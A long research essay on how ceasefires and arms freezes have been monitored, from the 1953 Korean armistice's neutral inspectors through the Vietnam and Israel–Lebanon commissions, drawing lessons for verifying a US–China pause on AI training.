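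The data end in 1997, and ceasefires in both groups have failed since. India and Pakistan fought again in 1999, and the United States and Iraq in 2003, although both ceasefires had UN observers. Armenia and Azerbaijan, whose ceasefire Fortna lists as having no peacekeepers, returned to full-scale war in 2020.

Much of the later research deals with civil wars. The case studies in *Ceasefires* (2025) include Bosnia, Burundi, Sudan, Colombia and Syria. Fortna made a similar comparison for civil wars in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* and again found that peacekeeping helps. GSDRC's summary of that study, *Does peacekeeping keep peace*, reports that peacekeepers went to 41 of 115 civil wars and reduced the risk of another war by more than 55%. Observer missions reduced it by about 81%, and missions with a mandate to enforce the peace by just under half. Only one of the estimates for separate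 types of mission was statistically significant, and enforcement missions probably went to the worst wars. Still, these figures give no reason to think that monitors must be able to fight to be useful.

### Which clauses matter

Monitoring is only one part of an agreement. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna tested whether an agreement's terms make peace last or merely reflect how willing the parties already were to stop fighting. She found that stronger agreements lasted longer, even after controlling for how hard each peace was to keep. She singled out demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outside states, peacekeeping, and joint commissions that settle disputes, and her book *Peace Time* names the same four measures.

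Neither list includes limits on arms. However, *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019), a review written for mediators, lists arms and troop controls among the measures that Fortna associated with longer peace, along with buffer zones and the withdrawal of forces. The evidence for arms limits is therefore less clear than for the other four measures. Any effect they have is also hard to isolate, because agreements that limit arms often provide for peacekeepers as well.

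This is a problem for an AI pause, because a cap on training runs is closer to an arms limit than to any of the four better-supported measures. A demilitarised zone would add little, since it reduces accidents by keeping soldiers apart, and American and Chinese data centres are already thousands of miles apart. No outside state is strong enough to guarantee the agreement against both powers. A joint commission could carry over most directly, because the two governments would need somewhere to take complaints about suspicious activity before restarting their own training in response.

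Outside guarantees seem to matter more in civil wars, and the reason bears on how a pause should treat chips. According to Kane, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiated settlements ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Walter argued that rebels usually have to give up their weapons, after which the government can break its promises at little risk, so rebels will agree only if an outsider guarantees their safety. States that sign a ceasefire keep their armies, so each can still punish the other for cheating.

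An AI pause that left chips in place would preserve the same ability to respond in kind, because each side could answer a breach by resuming its own training. It would also make it easier for either side to return suddenly to forbidden training. If both sides destroyed their chips, neither could respond quickly in this way, and each would depend more on inspectors to make sure that the other had hidden none. Negotiators would have to choose between these risks, and the ceasefire studies do not establish which is greater.

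### Shifts in power and pressure from outside

Suzanne Werner, another political scientist, put more weight on changes in power than on monitoring. A settlement tends to reflect what each side thinks it could win by fighting on, so a side that later becomes much stronger may expect to gain more from a new war than from the old terms. Fortna reports that *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Werner's study of wars from 1816 to 1992, found such shifts to be the most important cause of renewed war. Enforcement by third parties, including peacekeeping, appeared to make another war more likely.

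Werner acknowledges that this second result might be misleading, because outsiders tend to step in where peace is weakest. Fortna adds that peacekeeping did not exist before the Second World War, so a study reaching back to 1816 is a poor test of it. Her own data also link changes in relative power to renewed war, as in the main finding, but she notes that the cause could run the other way, since a state that expects to fight often builds up its forces first.

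The two accounts are compatible if monitors mainly prevent wars that neither side planned. Monitors can clear up a misunderstanding or ease tension at a border, but they cannot make peace attractive to a government that now expects to win a war. UN observers were in place when Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, but they could not stop the attack. Monitors of an AI pause would face the same limit if the pause let one side gain a lead by other means.

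In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Werner and Amy Yuen challenged the case for strong agreements. They found that ceasefires were more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the parties to stop fighting. Such pressure can halt a war before the two sides agree about who would win it, and they may resume fighting when the pressure eases. Werner and Yuen found only limited evidence that detailed terms could keep such ceasefires from failing. There are so few wars to study that researchers can reach different conclusions by controlling for different factors, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

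The effect of outside pressure on a ceasefire seems to depend on the kind of pressure. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, examined ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when she compared ceasefires that were alike except for the pressure. Since no third country could coerce both the United States and China by force, other states would have only diplomatic and economic pressure, the two less promising kinds. They could still help a pause that both powers already wanted, for example by supplying inspectors, but they probably could not sustain an unwanted one.

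### Do truces only postpone peace?

The strategist Edward Luttwak went further in *Give War a Chance* (1999), arguing that outsiders should often leave a war alone. He thought wars end in a stable peace when fighting has exhausted both sides enough for them to accept a settlement, and that an early ceasefire lets them recover before they reach that point. Critics of the long UN mission in Cyprus similarly complain that peacekeepers keep violence so low that neither side has much reason to compromise.

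Fortna points out that the complaint about Cyprus depends on peacekeepers preventing violence, so it cannot explain why war resumed more often where they were present. She also cites the Sinai, where a UN force kept Egyptian and Israeli troops apart after the 1973 war while the two governments moved towards the peace treaty they signed in 1979. President Sadat of Egypt could hardly have visited Jerusalem in 1977 if the armies had been fighting on the border.

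Time may also help. Fortna and Werner both found that peace is most fragile just after a ceasefire and becomes more stable as it lasts. If exhaustion kept the peace, one might expect the risk to be lowest right after the fighting and to rise as the armies recovered. But the pattern they found may arise partly because the weakest ceasefires collapse early, so those that remain after ten years would be safer on average even if none had become stronger.

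Luttwak's argument fits some cases, such as Korea, which still has no peace treaty, and Cyprus, which remains divided. Whether those outcomes count as failures depends on what would have happened without a ceasefire. The argument would also be a weaker objection to an AI pause than to a truce, because a race to build more capable models need not exhaust either side or bring them closer to a settlement. Even a pause that left the rivalry between the United States and China unresolved could give researchers more time to learn how to control the systems that both countries want to build.

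## What happened when neutral inspectors policed an arms freeze in Korea?

The Korean armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting and tried to prevent an arms race. Its reinforcement ban barred either side from bringing in more troops or better weapons than it already had in Korea, and the armistice placed officers from four other countries at the ports to check. This is probably the closest precedent for a freeze on AI capability. The inspections lasted less than three years and the ban on new weapons less than four, but the armistice is still in force.

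### What the two sides agreed to freeze

Under paragraph 13(c), each side could replace soldiers at the end of their tour, man for man, but the total it had brought into Korea since the armistice could never exceed the total it had sent out. Neither side could bring in more than 35,000 on rotation in any month, and both had to report arrivals and departures every day.

Paragraph 13(d) let each side replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition it had lost, worn out or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type", in the text published by the USC US-China Institute. Each side had to report every incoming shipment and explain what had happened to the old items.

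Replacement troops and weapons could enter only through five listed "ports of entry" on each side, which included harbours, railway stations and airfields. In the south these were Incheon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan, and in the north they were Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju. Watching a few entry points takes less work than searching a whole country, and tracking AI chips from the few firms that supply them has the same advantage.

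The armistice text had gaps that caused trouble later. It did not require an inventory of the weapons already in Korea, so an inspector who found a fighter plane had no agreed record of whether it had arrived before or after the ceasefire. It also did not define "combat aircraft", so the two sides had to settle on a definition afterwards, which appears in the United Nations Command's *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement* (2017). Inspectors also had to make sure that replacements were no better than the originals, but paragraph 42 gave them no right to examine secret designs.

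The port system was a compromise. According to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), the UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, first wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The northern side refused, and on 3 December 1951 it proposed that officers from neutral countries inspect a list of ports instead. The negotiators then argued over airfields, troop rotation, the make-up of the teams and the number of ports, according to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*. The UN Command got inspectors into North Korea, but only at places the North had agreed to.

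### Two evenly divided commissions

The armistice created a joint commission and a neutral one. The Military Armistice Commission, the joint one, had five officers from each side and no chairman. It oversaw the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide between the armies, and its job was to settle violations by negotiation.

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission monitored the reinforcement ban. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The northern side had also wanted the Soviet Union, but the UN Command refused. "Neutral" meant only that a country had sent no combat troops to the war, and Poland and Czechoslovakia were allied with the Soviet Union, which armed the North.

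The neutral commission had 20 inspection teams, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams were based at the ports. The other ten stayed near Panmunjom, where the two sides had negotiated, ready to visit any place outside the demilitarised zone where one side reported a violation. These visits were an early form of challenge inspection, in which inspectors go at short notice to a place where one party suspects a breach.

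The teams could not rule on violations. They reported to the neutral commission, which evaluated their findings and passed them to the joint commission. An official finding against North Korea therefore needed the support of Polish or Czechoslovak officers on the neutral commission and of North Korean or Chinese officers on the joint commission. A report by individual members of a team counted as "information only".

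### Apples and scrap metal

The teams that went to the northern ports in August 1953 found little to inspect. Only Manpo and Sinuiju had noticeable traffic, according to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006), which draws on Swedish and Swiss records. Inspectors had to give two hours' notice of each check, saw only the shipments that North Korean officials had announced, and could not see original documents, so they had no independent record to compare the cargo with. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the results always matched the declared figures exactly, but this showed only that the announced trains carried what officials had declared.

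Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, described an inspection at Sinuiju on 12 November 1953. The party numbered about thirty, with interpreters and liaison officers. At one railway station they saw a large number of boxes of apples, and at the next some scrap metal. Grafström asked whether they could cross the bridge over the Yalu river as tourists, and the North Koreans twice refused because it was a border. A Swiss letter of July 1954, listed in Dodis' *Schweiz. Delegation in der Neutralen Kommission für die Überwachung des Waffenstillstandes*, relayed an officer's report that the teams' work in North Korea bordered on farce. (Dodis is the research centre that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents.)

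Weapons could enter North Korea by other routes. Its land border with China is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and the ports of entry covered only a few points on it. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence of military aircraft arriving outside those ports. *The End of 13D*, a 1957 article in the American magazine Time, reported that the North had laid railway tracks around the ports and brought in trainloads of new equipment. Both accounts come from the southern side of the dispute. The inspectors could hardly confirm or refute them from the ports, and the mobile teams seldom travelled. Only four of the ten teams made any trips in 1953, and the commission then cut their number to six.

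Grafström thought effective control would take "at least one hundred or so inspection sites" on both sides, instead of five. If he meant a hundred on each side, with four officers at each, the commission would have needed 800 officers, ten times the 80 in its original inspection teams. More sites would have achieved little unless the inspectors could also arrive unannounced and read the freight records.

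### The search at Uiju

On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked the neutral commission to send a mobile team to the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. The Command had intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters hidden in transport containers.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused the request for an inspection. They asked how anyone could have moved aircraft that way, and argued that the side facing an inspection could turn a mobile team away, although the armistice gave it no such right. They then claimed that the request contained a formal mistake, and the commission had to check the original wording to show that it did not. When the team finally reached Uiju, it searched the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers.

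The Swiss member then asked to see the base's flight log to establish whether the fighters there had been at the base during the war or had arrived later. The commander refused immediately. The Czechoslovak members proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war, but Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, and the joint commission received no report.

The search did not prove the accusation. The delay gave North Korea time to hide any containers, but there may have been none to hide. An agreed inventory from July 1953 would have made the age of the aircraft much easier to establish. Governments planning an AI pause could avoid the same problem by declaring and counting their chips before the pause begins. Otherwise either side could claim that a newly discovered cluster had existed before the pause.

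The commission had already split in August 1953, when the North asked it to investigate three prisoner-of-war camps in the South and the four members could not agree on what the team had found. By February 1954 the Swedish member was asking whether the commission should send teams to the North only when North Korea admitted a violation. The Swiss had hoped to vote independently, but according to Zala and colleagues, the decision went the North's way whenever they abstained. They had to vote with Sweden to keep the balance, which made them look like advocates for one side.

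Sweden and Switzerland could block inspections too. In November 1956, after most of the commission's work had ended, they turned down the North's request for a team to examine the wreckage of a South Korean fighter that it had shot down north of the demilitarised zone.

### What the reports could prove

In May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior officer on the joint commission, counted 162 reports on combat equipment from the northern side and 1,969 from his own. These figures could cover one year or nearly three, because Jonsson says the count starts when the armistice took effect but dates that to June 1955 instead of July 1953.

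The UN Command had more to report because it was moving large numbers of troops and a great deal of equipment through its ports, so the twelvefold gap alone doesn't show that North Korea hid imports. It is more telling that the northern reports never mentioned aircraft. According to Time, North Korea had no jets at the end of the war and more than 500 by the spring of 1957. If even a small part of that increase came from abroad after the armistice, North Korea broke paragraph 13(d) and hid the violation.

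The southern figures were unreliable for a different reason. Grafström complained in November 1953 that the UN Command was notoriously careless with its reports on equipment. Parsons, an American official, conceded in *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Parsons)*, written in November 1956, that because of inaccuracies soon after the armistice, the UN Command had not kept proper track of the destroyed and worn-out equipment it was entitled to replace. The two sides also followed different procedures for reporting equipment, according to a letter of May 1954 summarised by Dodis (1954), so even honest figures would have been hard to compare.

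As a result, the United States could not easily prove its accusation against the North in public. According to the UN summary record, when a UN body for Korea accused the North of a major build-up, a delegate in the General Assembly's political committee objected that the neutral commission had supplied no evidence for it. The commission had indeed supplied none, but it could not have done so, because half its members opposed the searches that might have found some. American officials relied on their own intelligence, and in February 1955 Washington was still asking its commander in Korea for a documented case it could publish.

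### Restrictions in the South

At first, the South let inspectors work more freely than the North did. They watched large troop rotations and checked replacement equipment. But from April 1954, the southern side copied the northern restrictions. Teams could no longer see original documents and had to apply before inspecting arriving troops.

The fullest criticism of the South comes from Fritz Real, who headed the Swiss delegation in 1956, although the UN Command had itself nominated Switzerland. He wrote his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), in January 1957, and Dodis published it in 2023. Real considered "massive" restrictions on the inspection teams in the South the central problem at the ports of entry, and thought them hard to reconcile with either the wording or the purpose of the armistice. The UN Command had handed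 much of the running of the ports to South Korean services, and it restricted the teams mainly to prevent clashes with South Koreans. It sometimes offered the teams a helicopter flight over a port instead of an inspection on the ground.

The teams were in real danger, which South Korean officials had helped to create. President Syngman Rhee's government had not signed the armistice and did not consider the commission neutral. Around New Year 1955, the chief of police urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country "peacefully", because he could not guarantee their safety. The UN Command also accused both delegations of spying.

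The Poles and Czechoslovaks seldom cited the South's restrictions in arguments. Real thought this was probably because they wanted to keep the commission alive, whatever they had to give up. He noted that most American charges against them concerned events before the summer of 1955.

Gard was wrong when he declared in 1956 that his side had cooperated fully with inspections. The North started the obstruction and probably hid more, because the South's supplies came through ports that foreigners could watch. But after April 1954 neither side allowed the access it had promised. By obstructing inspections too, the South lost the contrast that might have persuaded other governments that the North was to blame.

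### The end of the inspections, 1956

Sweden and Switzerland soon wanted to leave. In April 1954 they told Washington that they had expected a short assignment before a peace conference, and Sweden added that the commission could not enforce the limits on military strength (Office of the Historian, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*, 1954). American officials would have welcomed their departure, which would have ended the commission without an American breach of the armistice. The Swiss stayed because leaving when Washington wanted them to would have cast doubt on their neutrality. In May 1955 the commission proposed cutting the ports of entry from five to three on each side and staffing the remaining teams from two countries instead of four (Dodis, 1955). From that September only six fixed teams remained.

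The UN commander had wanted to go much further, and in early 1955 he recommended dissolving the commission and cancelling the whole reinforcement ban, by unilateral declaration if necessary. The reply, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955), records that the Defense Department supported him but the State Department thought the step politically and legally undesirable. The United States had concluded the armistice on behalf of the UN after consulting 15 other governments with troops in Korea, and it would have to consult them again.

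By 1956 the ban was also causing a practical problem. Assistant Secretary of State Walter Robertson explained at a meeting that January that the UN Command could not replace its old aircraft with identical types, because nobody made spare parts for them any more (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956*, 1956). He argued that more modern replacements would respect the spirit of the armistice, because the ban was meant to preserve a military balance that the North had already upset.

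AI chips would raise the same difficulty, since they fail and manufacturers stop making old models. If a pause allowed only identical replacements, each side's computing capacity would slowly shrink. If it allowed a newer model for each failed chip, capacity would grow. A cap on total computing power would avoid both results if inspectors could measure the new chips' performance.

On 31 May 1956 Gard announced that the UN Command was suspending the provisions that governed the inspectors' work in the South, citing the North's violations and the conduct of the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The neutral commission tried to arrange a withdrawal that both sides could accept, but the two sides were too far apart. On the evening of 8 June Gard informed the commission by letter that the suspension would take effect the next day. The four members met after midnight and agreed unanimously to recall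 every team, in the North as well as the South. By 12 June all the inspectors were back in Panmunjom.

According to the Office of the Historian, the UN Command called this a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had failed to honour, and said it would last as long as the North remained in default. Jonsson considers it a violation, because paragraphs 61 and 62 of the armistice required both sides to agree to any change. The American argument is respectable in principle and resembles the rule on material breaches that states later wrote into the Vienna Convention. But somebody has to establish the breach, and Real thought the neutral commission lacked the authority, and probably the evidence, to judge whether the UN Command's reasons were sound.

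### The end of the weapons ban, 1957

The ban on new weapons remained in force for another year without inspectors. The Office of the Historian's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* (1956) shows that Washington promised the UN Command would keep reporting troops and equipment to both commissions. The neutral commission, now little more than an office at Panmunjom, compiled statistics it could no longer check.

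American officials disagreed about whether to keep the ban. In his memorandum of November 1956, Parsons called paragraph 13(d) the most important part of the armistice after the ceasefire. Suspending it would legally free the North to bring in any weapons without reporting them. He thought only a sharp northern build-up could justify suspending it, and he saw none under way. This is consistent with the claims about the North's jets if most of the jets had arrived earlier. Parsons preferred a "liberal interpretation" that would let the UN Command bring in newer equipment while the ban stayed in place, and the Defense Department had tentatively agreed.

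The generals prevailed. In May 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that nuclear warheads would go to South Korea. On 21 June General Homer Litzenberg told the joint commission that the UN Command no longer considered itself bound by the limits in paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the North showed it was willing to comply. The northern delegate accused the United States of trying to turn South Korea into a base for "atomic warfare", according to the Office of the Historian. F-100 jets, which could carry nuclear bombs, began to deploy there after Litzenberg's announcement. American nuclear weapons arrived in January 1958 and stayed until 1991.

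It is hard to say how far northern cheating caused this and how far it served as an excuse. The South Korean historian Kim Bo-Young argues that the Americans removed the inspectors in 1956 to prepare for weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. Real also attributed the suspension to military plans, as well as to pressure from Rhee and impatience with slow Swiss and Swedish diplomacy. But in early 1955, when American complaints were mainly about modern weapons arriving in the North, the UN commander had asked to end the ban. Most likely, the North did cheat, the UN Command would have wanted newer weapons anyway, and the failure of inspection made it easier to justify getting them. If inspectors had been able to show that the North was complying, Washington would have found it much harder to persuade its allies.

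### Why the armistice outlived the freeze

Both sides were free to rearm after 1957, and both did. Full-scale war has not returned, though there have been serious clashes. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill the South Korean president, and days later North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a fight over trimming a tree in the demilitarised zone.

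The surviving commissions gave the two sides somewhere to talk during such crises. After the capture of the *Pueblo*, the Polish and Czechoslovak heads of delegation tried to mediate through their contacts with the North. The negotiations lasted eleven months and ended when the United States signed a statement of responsibility that North Korea had written. The joint commission met the day after the killings of 1976. Officers on both sides came to value the neutral commission once it could no longer interfere with their weapons. A Swedish general reported in 1958 that northern officers had privately called the commission the only obstacle to a new war.

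That was surely an exaggeration. The channel may have helped in 1968 and 1976, but the peace did not depend on it, since no war followed when North Korea later dismantled most of it. North Korea stopped attending full meetings of the joint commission in 1991, after a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior member. It forced out the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Generals resumed talks only in 1998, and then only occasionally.

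The demilitarised zone has lasted longer, though not in the form its drafters intended. Both sides sent in combat soldiers wearing police armbands. North Korea began fortifying its checkpoints in 1959, and the UN Command responded with defensive measures of its own. The zone still keeps the main armies apart, but it could not stop a planned invasion.

Deterrence better explains why the war did not resume. The United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea on 1 October 1953 and has kept troops there ever since, so any northern attack would probably have meant war with the United States. American nuclear weapons in the South may have added to the deterrent, but the armistice held for more than four years before they arrived and has held for 35 years since they left. In an August 1953 report to the United Nations, the UN Command listed its forces' strong defensive positions before the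 demilitarised zone, the joint commission and the reinforcement ban.

Alliances also restrained the Koreans. Rhee wanted to unify the country by force, but an American general had operational control of his army. North Korea could hardly fight a long war without Soviet or Chinese support, and China had already lost a great many soldiers in the Korean War. Since these alliances have never lapsed, we cannot tell from Korea what would have happened without them. They are still a more plausible explanation than the commissions for why war did not resume, because they lasted throughout, while the inspections, the weapons ban and most of the talks ended.

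The reinforcement ban may nevertheless have done some good while it lasted. It covered the early years, when ceasefires are most likely to fail. Parsons evidently believed in 1956 that it still restrained the North somewhat, although nobody can test that now.

The neutral commission met for the 3,000th time in January 2007, while North Korean guards looked on (Stars and Stripes, *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting*, 2007). Sweden and Switzerland now keep five officers each at Panmunjom, and two Polish officers join them about twice a year, according to the Swedish Armed Forces. The officers are in regular contact with the southern side but not with North Korea (Korean Medals, *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*). In April 2026 the three countries met in Warsaw and called the armistice the only legally binding safeguard against renewed fighting in Korea (Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission,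 2026).

The Korean ceasefire survived the loss of its reinforcement ban because the ban only supported it, and both sides had other reasons to keep it. An AI pause could not survive the loss of its freeze, since the freeze would be the whole agreement. The closest Korean parallel to a pause without inspectors is therefore the year from June 1956 to June 1957, when the UN Command still accepted the weapons ban but nobody could check either side. Within five months American officials were planning to bring in newer weapons by reinterpreting the ban, and after twelve months the UN Command abandoned it.

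## Did it matter who sat on the commission and how it voted?

Each side chose half the members of Korea's neutral commission, and nobody could break a tie. Negotiators elsewhere tried other designs. In 1949 UN officers chaired the commissions between Israel and its neighbours. In Vietnam in 1954, India's vote could decide disagreements between Canada and Poland, and in 1973 the four states supervising a second ceasefire there had to agree unanimously. In 2024 the United States, Israel's closest ally, became chair of the body monitoring the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon.

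| | Mixed Armistice Commissions, 1949 | Vietnam commission, 1954 | Vietnam commission, 1973 | Israel–Lebanon mechanism, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two or three officers from each party, plus the chair | India, Canada, Poland | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia, Poland | United States, France, Israel, Lebanon, the UN force in southern Lebanon |
| Chair | A UN officer with a vote | India | Rotated among the four | United States |
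| Voting rule | Unanimity if possible, otherwise a majority | Majority, but unanimity on the gravest violations | Unanimity | None in the text |
| Access | Wherever in the armistice area the commission thought necessary | 14 fixed points and mobile teams in border zones; elsewhere by consent | Teams at agreed sites, which relied on the parties for escorts and safety | Left for the mechanism to work out; the Lebanese army does the searching |
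| Power to publish | Reports to both parties, with a copy to the UN | Majority and minority reports to the states of the Geneva conference | Only unanimous reports counted as the commission's | No duty to publish |

### A UN officer with the deciding vote

Israel signed separate armistices with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria between February and July 1949, and each created a Mixed Armistice Commission. The head of the UN's observers in the region, or a senior officer he chose, chaired each commission and cast the deciding vote when the two sides split. A majority could order an investigation that one party opposed, but then only UN observers could carry it out.

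This arrangement produced the kind of verdict that the Korean commission never reached. In October 1953, after infiltrators had killed an Israeli mother and two of her children, Israeli soldiers attacked the Jordanian-held village of Qibya and killed nearly 70 people. The next day the commission found by majority vote that about half a battalion of Israel's regular army had crossed the line. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, publicly denied that the army had taken part and blamed border settlers. The UN Security Council censured Israel, but the raids continued. In February 1955 Israeli troops attacked an Egyptian army camp in Gaza. A majority of the commission again found against Israel, and the Security Council again condemned it. That September Egypt announced that it was buying arms from the Soviet bloc.

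Some chairs were reluctant to use their vote. When Israel complained in 1951 about Egypt's blockade of the Suez Canal, General William Riley, the American who led the UN observers, called the blockade an aggressive act but held that the commission had no power to stop it. In March 1954 gunmen killed 11 people on an Israeli bus in the Negev, and Israel asked the commission to condemn Jordan. The chair, an American naval officer, Elmo Hutchison, saw no proof that the killers had come from Jordan and abstained. That left the vote tied, and Israel walked out. Less than two weeks later Israeli troops raided the Jordanian village of Nahalin, and the commission condemned Israel in its absence.

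Israel stopped attending regular meetings of the Syrian commission in 1951 because it denied that the commission had authority over the demilitarised zone on that border. By 1966 tens of thousands of complaints from the two sides were waiting for a hearing. Ben-Gurion declared the Egyptian armistice dead during the Suez war of 1956, and after the war of June 1967 Israel treated all four agreements as finished. The UN replied that no clause let one party end them alone, so the commissions formally continued to exist. Majority voting let the commissions rule against a party, but it also gave a party that expected to lose a reason to stay away.

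### India between Canada and Poland

The Geneva agreement of July 1954 ended France's war in Vietnam and divided the country into two zones. The International Control Commission supervised the agreement. India chaired the commission, and the other members were Canada, from the Western camp, and Poland, from the Soviet camp.

Article 42 required unanimity on two kinds of violation that might restart the war: an army's refusal to move to its assigned zone, and an armed incursion into the other side's zone, waters or airspace. One member could therefore block a decision on these violations, but the commission then had to send majority and minority reports to the states that had attended the Geneva conference. Amendments to the agreement also needed all three votes. Most other recommendations passed by majority, so India usually had the deciding vote.

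The commission did well at first. The French and Vietnamese communist armies moved to their own zones within about 300 days, and hundreds of thousands of civilians also moved between zones. Both armies wanted to complete the move, and the commission mostly had to settle disputes about how to carry it out.

The commission had much less success with the reinforcement ban, which copied Korea's and listed 14 entry points, each with a fixed inspection team. Neither the South Vietnamese government nor the United States had signed the agreement. In 1956 Washington sent about 350 extra soldiers, officially to recover equipment the French had left behind, but many of them helped build up the South's army. North Vietnam later sent men and weapons south through Laos, bypassing the fixed teams.

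From December 1961, as President Kennedy expanded American aid, South Vietnam stopped the teams from inspecting cargo. They could watch aircraft carriers arrive with helicopters on board but could not tell how much equipment the ships unloaded. Inspectors of an AI pause would be in a similar position if they could watch deliveries to a data centre but not open the crates.

The commission's special report of 2 June 1962 found against both sides. India and Canada concluded that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons into the South to support attacks on its government. Poland dissented. The report also found that South Vietnam had broken the reinforcement ban by accepting American soldiers and equipment, and that its relationship with the United States amounted to a military alliance, which the agreement forbade.

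This judgement was more balanced than any the Korean commission reached, but it changed almost nothing. Britain and the Soviet Union, which had jointly chaired the Geneva conference, could not agree on any action. The number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose from about 3,000 at the end of 1961 to about 11,000 a year later, and the North kept sending men south.

India did not always side with Canada. In February 1965, after American aircraft bombed North Vietnam, India and Poland reported the raids as a violation. Canada wrote a minority statement blaming the raids on the North's campaign in the South.

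### Four members and a veto

The Paris agreement of January 1973, under which American troops left Vietnam, replaced that commission with the International Commission of Control and Supervision. The American side nominated Canada and Indonesia, and the North Vietnamese side nominated Hungary and Poland. The commission had up to 1,160 staff, far more than the Korean one, but it could issue a report only if all four members agreed. Otherwise, each member could send its own view to the parties, but these views did not count as commission reports.

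Fighting never fully stopped, and the commission could seldom say who was responsible. Canadian officers concluded from interviews with captured soldiers that North Vietnam had sent more troops south after the ceasefire, but Hungary and Poland would not endorse the finding. Michel Gauvin, who headed the Canadian delegation, tried to get around the veto by describing the disputes to journalists, which Canadians called the "open mouth policy". Investigators were also in danger. In April a missile brought down one of the commission's helicopters and killed all nine people on board, including a Canadian officer.

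Canada had joined on a trial basis, and on 29 May 1973 its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that it would leave by the end of July. He said that the parties were not keeping the ceasefire or using the commission as the agreement intended, and that some members would not investigate impartially. Canada had also wanted a standing political body to receive the commission's reports and act on them, but no effective one existed. After nearly two decades on the earlier commission, Canada did not want to repeat the experience. Iran took its place, and the commission stayed until North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975.

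The unanimity rule explains why the commission said so little, but it does little to explain the war. The commission observed large exchanges of prisoners, which both sides wanted. But the two sides wanted incompatible things on the use of force, and a majority finding would have met the same response as the 1962 report.

### An American chair in southern Lebanon

The most recent of the four bodies has no voting rule. It dates from November 2024, when Israel and Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, stopped fighting after more than a year of war. The United States and France's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024) set out what the two governments understood Israel and Lebanon to have accepted. Israel would end offensive operations and withdraw within 60 days. Hezbollah was not a party, but Lebanon would prevent it from attacking Israel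 and begin dismantling its weapons sites in the south. Israel and Lebanon both kept a right of self-defence.

A committee called the Mechanism was to "monitor, verify, and assist in ensuring enforcement". The United States chaired it with French support, and UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, hosted its meetings. Israel and Lebanon were to report alleged violations to the Mechanism and to UNIFIL, but the agreement left inspection procedures to the Mechanism.

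In December 2025, such an inspection probably prevented an Israeli air strike, at least for a time, but it did not settle whether the target had held weapons. Israel had warned residents of Yanuh, a village in southern Lebanon, that it was about to bomb a building where it said Hezbollah kept military equipment. According to the March 2026 edition of the United Nations' regular report on the area, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)*, the Lebanese army had already searched the building in coordination with the Mechanism. The army searched again while peacekeepers secured the outside, and reported finding no weapons. Israel then suspended the strike. In January, Israel said it had killed a Hezbollah liaison officer. It said the officer had learned of the search from the Lebanese army and warned others, who then moved the weapons out.

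Each government kept its own count of violations. Israel said in December 2025 that Hezbollah had broken the ceasefire more than 1,900 times, and Lebanon had counted 4,229 Israeli violations by mid-November. The Mechanism was not required to publish a count that outsiders could compare with these. UNIFIL published what it saw, but its radars missed some kinds of fire.

| UNIFIL's observations | 21 Oct 2025 – 20 Feb 2026 | 21 Feb – 20 June 2026 | 21 June – 20 Oct 2026 |
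|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 11 | 2,418 | 521 |
| Violations of Lebanese airspace | 3,091 | 9,993 | 5,207 |

In the first of these periods UNIFIL also detected 242 trajectories of projectiles fired north from the Israeli side of the boundary and none fired south. It found unauthorised weapons in southern Lebanon 114 times. By February 2026 UN human rights officials had verified that Israeli operations had killed at least 134 civilians in Lebanon since the ceasefire. No casualties had been reported in Israel. Israel still held five positions inside Lebanon, more than a year after the 60 days ran out.

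Hezbollah fired on Israel on 2 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and full-scale war resumed. The United States, which chaired the Mechanism, was now fighting Iran, Hezbollah's patron. On 18 March the Mechanism told UNIFIL that it had suspended its meetings until further notice, according to the July edition of the same UN report. Israel's foreign minister complained that the first rockets had come from a place Israel had repeatedly reported to the Lebanese army. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 4,106 people killed in Lebanon by 20 June.

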